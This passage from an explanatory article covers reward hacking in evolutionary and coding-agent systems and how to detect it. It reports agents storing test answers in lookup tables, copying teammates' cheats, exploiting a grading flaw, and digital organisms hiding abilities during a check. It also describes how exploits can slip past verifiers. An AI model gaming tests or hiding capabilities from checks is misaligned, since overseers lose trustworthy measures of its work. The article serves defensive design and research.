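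Selection on visible tests can discard the better program, as it did in one run where the task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it. Selection on the hidden tests would have kept the genuine compiler, which is why AIDE² uses a private grade.

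Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but say that this database was not a deliberate hack. The gap is a good measure of how far visible scores overstate quality, but it probably overstates how much the agents exploited the tests, because code can fail on combined features without any deliberate cheating.

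Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the average gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points for the C compiler. A lack of information about the aim explains some of the gap, and the difficulty of the task explains some of the rest.

SpecBench comes closer to showing inheritance than the reports from use, because a later version starts from its parent's code and can keep any exploit in it. Under AIDE, an agent sees only the versions on the path from the starting program to the one it is editing, so it can't copy an exploit from a sibling. But Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at each step without tracing particular exploits, so a gap that persists for many steps could come from one inherited exploit or from new ones at every step.

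### Copying between agents that are not related

A cheat can also spread without reproduction, because language-model agents read one another's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using two small models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. They showed a few of a cheating model's passing programs to an agent based on another model, then asked it to solve a different problem. They counted a program as a hack only if they found a known trick in its code and it passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter set that blocked the trick.

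They tested 14 target models. For five of them, the table shows the share of answers that were hacks, using the more contagious of the two sources.

| Target model | After seeing 3 programs | After seeing 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the open-weight targets stayed near zero, perhaps because they could not work the trick into their own code. The trick that spread best looked like ordinary testing code. Fewer agents copied the other source's trick, which looked out of place in a solution.

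Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains. The first agent read the cheating model's programs, and each later agent read only the passing programs of the agent before it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains, and in one they became more common and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

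A simple formula predicts whether a rare hack will spread. Suppose a small share x of the programs in circulation contain the hack and each agent reads k of them. The chance of seeing one hacked program is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent copies the hack after seeing it once, and let u be the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen no hacks. The share after the next step is then approximately

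x′ = Rx, where R = kθ / u

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Suppose agents read five programs and copy a hack 10% of the time after seeing it once. If they can pass 80% of tasks without the hack, R is about 0.6 and the hack fades. If they can pass only 30%, R is about 1.7 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer programs without the hack for agents to read instead. The formula assumes that agents pick programs at random, and it applies only while the hack is rare.

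In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

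Labelling a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Models also differed greatly here, but in a different order. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while most of the OpenAI models that Vaid tested readily copied the cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an older Claude model was among those that copied most readily, and GPT-5.5 almost never copied after seeing other agents' programs. The studies used different model versions and instructions, so either ranking is weak evidence of how a company's models behave in general.

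Exploits can also spread much faster when agents copy them than when they inherit them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a large group of agents was trying to prove 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the grading program. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a library the agents shared.

None of these experiments measures inheritance, because no agent was the offspring of another. The models and their instructions stayed the same, and only the material the agents read changed. Even in Hu and colleagues' chains, where one agent's passing programs go to the next, each new agent is a fresh copy of the same model.

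Vaid's follow-up tests suggest that the effect depends heavily on that material. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. An inherited exploit, by contrast, would still be in the harness when the next problem arrived.

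The two routes could easily combine in a system that evolves agents. AIDE²'s outer-loop agent reads all the earlier candidates, including the rejected ones, so it can bring a trick from a failed branch into the surviving lineage. If a rewrite then put that trick into the harness, later agents would inherit it. To tell which route a cheat had taken, researchers would have to test descendants that could not read the record of earlier attempts and compare them with unrelated agents that could.

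## How exploits are detected and kept from reproducing

A designer who distrusts a high score can score the candidate again, change the test, look at how the candidate works or compare it with its ancestors. These checks catch different problems. Scoring the candidate again shows whether the first score was luck, but it doesn't reveal an exploit that works reliably. Reading the code may reveal that exploit, though not whether luck raised the score.

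### Scoring the best candidates again

Re-evaluating only the leaders saves computation. Such and colleagues scored about 1,000 networks on one game each, so giving every network 30 more would have required about 31 times as many games per generation. They replayed only the top ten, which added 300 games and cut the noise in those ten scores by a factor of about 5.5.

This protected only the choice of elite. The other parents still qualified on one game each, and a good network that played its first game badly never reached the top ten. For their published scores, Such and colleagues tested the best elite from each run on 200 more games.

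Replays can also confirm that a surprising score was not luck. One network, generated at random without any evolution, scored 3,620 on the game Frostbite, where a well-known reinforcement-learning method averaged 797. The network's median score over 200 games with varied starts was 3,170.

In *Half a billion simulations*, Schmitt, Rey-Coyrehourcq and colleagues (2015) used evolution to find settings for a model of how early towns grew. They scored each candidate on 100 simulations, but expected a few of the millions of candidates to score well by luck, so they spent one evaluation in every hundred on re-testing an old candidate. After the run, they simulated each of the 200 finalists another 10,000 times and discarded any that another finalist now beat overall, which left 62. Some of the other 138 may have lost by tiny margins, so the number discarded does not measure how many were lucky.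 The final check took two million of the nearly 500 million simulations.

### A betting test for new parents

A fixed number of repeats is wasteful when one candidate is obviously better and too small when two are close. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that stops when the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Give the parent and the candidate the same question.
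3. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the question.
4. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the parent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
5. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the questions run out first.

A candidate that is no better than its parent wins, on average, at most half of the questions that only one of them answers correctly. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, which average to 1, so the bets are at best fair. If the stake could grow from 1 to 20 more than one time in 20, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would make an average profit from a fair game, which is impossible. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting such a candidate, however long it runs.

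The quickest route to acceptance is eight wins in a row. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

ZayxShawn tried this on small language models whose prompts evolved over many rounds. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The usual rule, which accepts any candidate with a higher score, also accepted many other edits. On a fresh set of 120 questions, 30% to 42% of its accepted edits brought no improvement, and 10% to 33% did harm. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run.

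In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

These results come from three to five runs per setting with one family of models. A simpler test that compared parent and candidate on a fixed number of shared questions did about as well in both experiments, so much of the benefit seems to come from testing both on the same questions and requiring strong evidence.

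PACE also misses small improvements. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the questions that separate it from its parent. A candidate that wins 60% is better than its parent, but the test will usually reject it. Smaller bets would help. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, that candidate would typically need about 150 such questions to pass.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances. The limit also holds only if the candidate has not adapted to the questions. An exploit that gains points on 40% of the questions and loses none would pass after about 20 questions, faster than most real improvements.

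### Fixed seeds and held-out tests

The next option is to change the test. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code, which makes this a practical question for many more people. Customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines, so they are responsible for most of the safeguards.

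Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises scoring candidates with fixed random seeds and validating the winners on held-out data after the run. A seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. For example, a simulator that generates random terrain will produce the same terrain whenever it is given the same seed.

Fixing the terrain seed makes scores repeatable and stops one walker from winning because it drew easier ground than its siblings. But a walker whose stride happens to suit that terrain has the same advantage in every evaluation, rather than a single lucky score. Its offspring inherit the stride, so selection can increasingly overfit the population to that terrain.

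In the earlier example of ten siblings, merit had a standard deviation of 1 and noise had one of 2. If all of the noise comes from how well each walker suits the terrain it draws, and every round supplies the same amount of new variation, then ten rounds with fresh terrain each time add about 7 points of merit, and the latest winner's score includes about 3 points of luck. Ten rounds on one fixed terrain add the same 7 points of merit, plus about 27 points that come only from suiting that terrain. Real systems will usually fall between these cases.

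A compromise is to draw new seeds each round and use them for all the siblings in that round:

| Seeds | Do siblings face the same conditions? | How long does selection reward a fit to one terrain? |
|---|---|---|
| New for every candidate | No | One evaluation |
| Same for the whole run | Yes | The whole run |
| New each round, shared by siblings | Yes | One round |

The last option requires the designer to score surviving parents again each round, because their old scores came from different conditions.

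Fixed seeds do little harm when the designer wants one finished object. If a program finds a better arrangement of spheres because of a lucky seed, the arrangement is still better. Fixed seeds are riskier when the evolved program has to handle new cases, which makes Google's second recommendation, the held-out test, essential. Running the test only at the end keeps it independent of selection, but by then selection may have favored an overfitted lineage for the whole run.

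New data will not expose an exploit that works on all data of the same kind, such as the rule Ellefsen's foragers used, which was to eat every other object. A useful held-out test therefore also varies features that the designer thinks should not matter, such as the order of questions, the simulator's time step or the way the simulator measures distance.

### Suspicious scores and suspicious code

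Designers can spot some exploits by their suspiciously good scores, as with Feldt's braking software and Krcah's somersaulting poles. They can automate part of this check by working out in advance which scores are possible.

One common benchmark asks a program to pack 26 circles into a unit square and scores it by the sum of their radii. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score is false. This check takes almost no computation, but a false score of 2.7 would pass.

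Google Cloud suggests several other cheap checks:

- Reject programs that use certain Python functions and modules, such as those that reach the operating system or run text as code.
- Confirm that the program has not changed any code outside the part that is supposed to evolve.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer.
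- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.

A list of forbidden functions stops only the tricks its designer thought of. The AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list could have done so without calling any function on Google's list. An evaluator could block that trick by copying the output into an ordinary list before measuring it. Running a program twice also fails to catch a lucky random seed written into its code, because the program gives the same answer both times.

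The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied included a language model that searched each new setup for loopholes the developers had seen before. It caught common problems before an expensive run began, but new hacks still often appeared during evolution, so users had to inspect the results themselves. Some let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear, and some checked whether gains on the score chart were larger than rounding error. One asked for a separate record of the best score among solutions that broke no rules.

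### Vesper's verifier

Language models can review evolved programs when there are thousands of them, too many for people to read. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that evolves programs and includes this kind of review. After a program is scored, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps programs flagged as exploits out of the parent pool.

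Vesper was tested on the 26-circle problem with two models writing the programs, and each setting was run twice. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the share of programs that the verifier flagged and the best valid score from either run.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged | Best score with verifier | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
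| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Vesper's verifier never improved the best valid score. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, which is true in the sense that without it, the highest recorded score, more than ten billion, came from a cheat. But when they removed every score above 3 from the results without the verifier, the valid programs that remained were just as good as those found with it. The cheats apparently had not ruined the search, although they could easily have become parents. Each of Vesper's five islands, or separate subpopulations, held at most five programs, and 70% of parents came from the top fifth, so a cheat in first place would have supplied most of the parents on its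 island.

The weaker model did worse with the verifier, even though the verifier flagged nothing. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the tokens the verifier used, which left fewer for new programs. But runs with the verifier still produced 92% to 97% as many programs as runs without it, and each setting had only two runs, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

Nobody checked the verifier's decisions by hand, so the percentages show only how many programs it flagged. They may include programs that didn't cheat and miss subtle cheats. They also only weakly support the paper's conclusion that more capable models cheat more, since they come from two models and one task. The most useful missing comparison is with a simple score limit applied during the run, which would have blocked cheats with enormous scores with almost no extra computation.

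### Judges compared with hidden tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked a judge against people, though not in an evolutionary setting. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files, but hid up to ten of the tests for each problem. They counted hard-coded answers and altered tests as reward hacking, and counted rough shortcuts, such as always returning 0 for large inputs, separately.

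The published percentages imply that, on the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of these were clear hacks, three were shortcuts and four were honest attempts with an ordinary bug. Three other shortcuts passed even the hidden tests, because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

A judge based on GPT-5 did better. On the same problems, it caught every known case from the two agents used to test the judges and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program with an adjustable setting. Several older models did about as well, although GPT-3.5 missed four cases. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though most of these mistakes were arguable.

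The comparison favors the judges. There were only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed solutions that some automatic check had already flagged, so a hack that passed every check would count as honest. Gabor and colleagues still consider hidden tests useful as a first filter that takes little compute, because no clear hack of a sound problem passed them unless its program was correct anyway.

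Hidden tests are more valuable for large programs like those in SpecBench. A judge looking for dishonest code might find nothing wrong with a database whose parts were all written in good faith but don't work together. Zhao and colleagues contrast SpecBench with EvilGenie, where it is easy to tamper with tests.

A judge that is good at detecting cheating can still be poor at telling which of two agents is better. A single line that reads the answers from the test file is enough to identify a cheat, and that line is in the code every time, whereas a small difference in merit shows up only over many attempts. If one agent solves 50% of tasks and another solves 53%, it takes about 4,400 attempts by each to detect the difference reliably, so a judge who reads one attempt from each has almost no evidence of which is better. That would explain why the language-model judges tested by Zeng and colleagues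 did no better than random choice at picking the better of two skills.

This suggests using a judge to exclude candidates and measurements to rank them. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* similarly advises against using a language model's ratings as the live score, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. For subjective aims, it suggests having an expert pick the better output in each of a series of pairs, then fitting a fixed formula to those choices. The formula removes the noise, but evolution can then search for flaws in it.

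### Ofria's organisms

Lehman and colleagues describe an unusual problem Charles Ofria had with a check that removed candidates from a population. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space and computing time. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and faster replication would have obscured the answer, so he used the check to try to stop faster replication from evolving.

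Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant returned to the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they received them, so the system put them back in the main environment, where they replicated faster than their parents.

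He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could benefit from the task in the main environment.

Each mutant took the test once, and exact copies of a survivor did not have to take it. A mutant passed by not performing the task, so even one that performed it 90% of the time had a one-in-ten chance of passing, and each new mutant of the same kind had another chance. Repeated trials preserve an unreliable exploit among siblings in the same way, but here the organisms gained by sometimes failing to show an ability.

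Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage. As the population evolved, the system eliminated any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why this worked when the earlier tests had not. Presumably it helped that appearing slow in a single test no longer protected an organism permanently.

### When a check becomes part of the fitness measure

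Ofria's test determined which organisms could reproduce, so it had become part of the fitness measure. Selection therefore favoured passing the test as much as replicating quickly.

The same applies to any check that removes candidates from the parent pool. If Vesper's verifier rejects nine in ten plain copies of an exploit but only five in ten copies with a reassuring comment in the code, the comment makes the exploit five times as likely to reproduce. Selection will favour the comment even if no agent sees the verifier's decisions. AIDE²'s private grade likewise stopped being a held-out evaluation of that lineage once it was used to decide which agents survived.

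Checks are still worth including in selection, because an exploit that must also get past a verifier is harder to find, and some will be too hard for the search to reach. But to know whether the checks have worked, a designer needs another test that has never affected reproduction.

Google's instructions conflict on how to add a correctness check to the score. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, which gives any incorrect program a failing score, however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can build on partial progress. But partial credit lets a program trade correctness for speed, and *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may break a rule despite the penalty if doing so raises the overall score. One way to combine the two approaches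 is to give partial credit to ordinary parents but let only fully correct programs become the elite or the final winner.

### Patching and starting again

Experimenters usually add a new check in response to an exploit that someone has already found. Lehman describes a cycle in which an intuitive fitness measure produces something absurd, the experimenter sees why only in hindsight and changes the measure, and the search may then find another exploit that needs a patch. In its instructions, Google allows for the same cycle by warning that it may take two or three trial runs to set the weights of a combined score.

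Repeated patching can work, as it did for Sims and for the users of GenProg. A patch only has to make the remaining exploits harder to find than real improvements. This is more difficult when a capable language model proposes the candidates.

After a designer patches the fitness measure, all members of the existing population may still carry the exploit, along with any harmful traits that spread with it, and their stored scores still come from the old measure. Lineage records help the designer remove the exploit. Vesper, for example, stores each program as a branch in the version-control system Git, so a designer could trace an exploit to the first program that had it and, after rescoring the surviving candidates, restart from that program's parent.

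Lehman also writes that a quick measurement can guide the search but is easier to exploit, while careful human assessment takes too much effort to guide it. People could choose the parents, but they soon tire of it. He points to methods that learn an approximate fitness measure and save the more demanding tests for the candidates where they would be most informative.

### A sensible order of checks

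If several checks reject candidates independently, total compute is lowest when they run in increasing order of the compute each uses divided by the share of candidates it rejects. Starting with the check that uses the least compute is a good start but not always the best order. Suppose one check uses 1 unit of compute and rejects 10% of candidates, and another uses 5 units and rejects 80%. Their ratios are 10 and 6.25, so the second check should go first. That order uses an average of 5.2 units per candidate, compared with 5.5 the other way round.

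Safety can be a reason to break this rule. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* places structural checks before the main code runs. One program deleted GenProg's target files, and a check that runs after such a deletion may be too late to protect the scores of other candidates.

Consider a hypothetical run with 100 rounds of 50 programs, in which a full evaluation takes ten minutes, the most that Google recommends. A one-minute test rejects 40% of the programs. The checks could run in this order:

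| Stage | Check | Candidates | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Score an empty program and a constant answer, and look for known loopholes | A handful | Under an hour |
| Before each program runs | Look for forbidden functions and protect the scoring files | 5,000 | Seconds each |
| First test | Run a one-minute test and reject impossible scores | 5,000 | 83 hours |
| Full test | Score the remaining programs on seeds shared within the round | 3,000 | 500 hours |
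| Choosing parents | Have a judge read the code of the top three in each round | 300 | 300 model calls |
| Choosing parents | Score the same three four more times with fresh seeds | 300 | 200 hours |
| After the run | Score five finalists 50 times each on new and altered tests | 5 | 42 hours |

Evaluation takes about 825 hours in total, slightly less than the 833 hours needed to run the full test once on all 5,000 programs. The short test saves enough time for the later checks, although it will also reject some programs that would have done well on the full test.

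A person should also inspect the leading program every ten rounds or so, and whenever the best score jumps. If the leader is a walker, the person should watch it walk. If it is a long program, the person can examine its output and compare its code with its parent's, since the change that caused the jump is likely to be much shorter than the program.

The check in the first row deserves attention even though it takes little effort. Before evolution began, scoring an empty list would have exposed the flaw in GenProg's sorting test, and scoring a motionless tower would have exposed the flaw in Krcah's first measure of jumping.

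The final tests should not be used for selection, including selection between whole runs. Suppose every run ends in an exploit and the final tests miss it 10% of the time. A designer who keeps rerunning evolution until a winner passes has a 41% chance of accepting an exploit within five runs. After a failure, the designer therefore needs new final tests as well as a patch.
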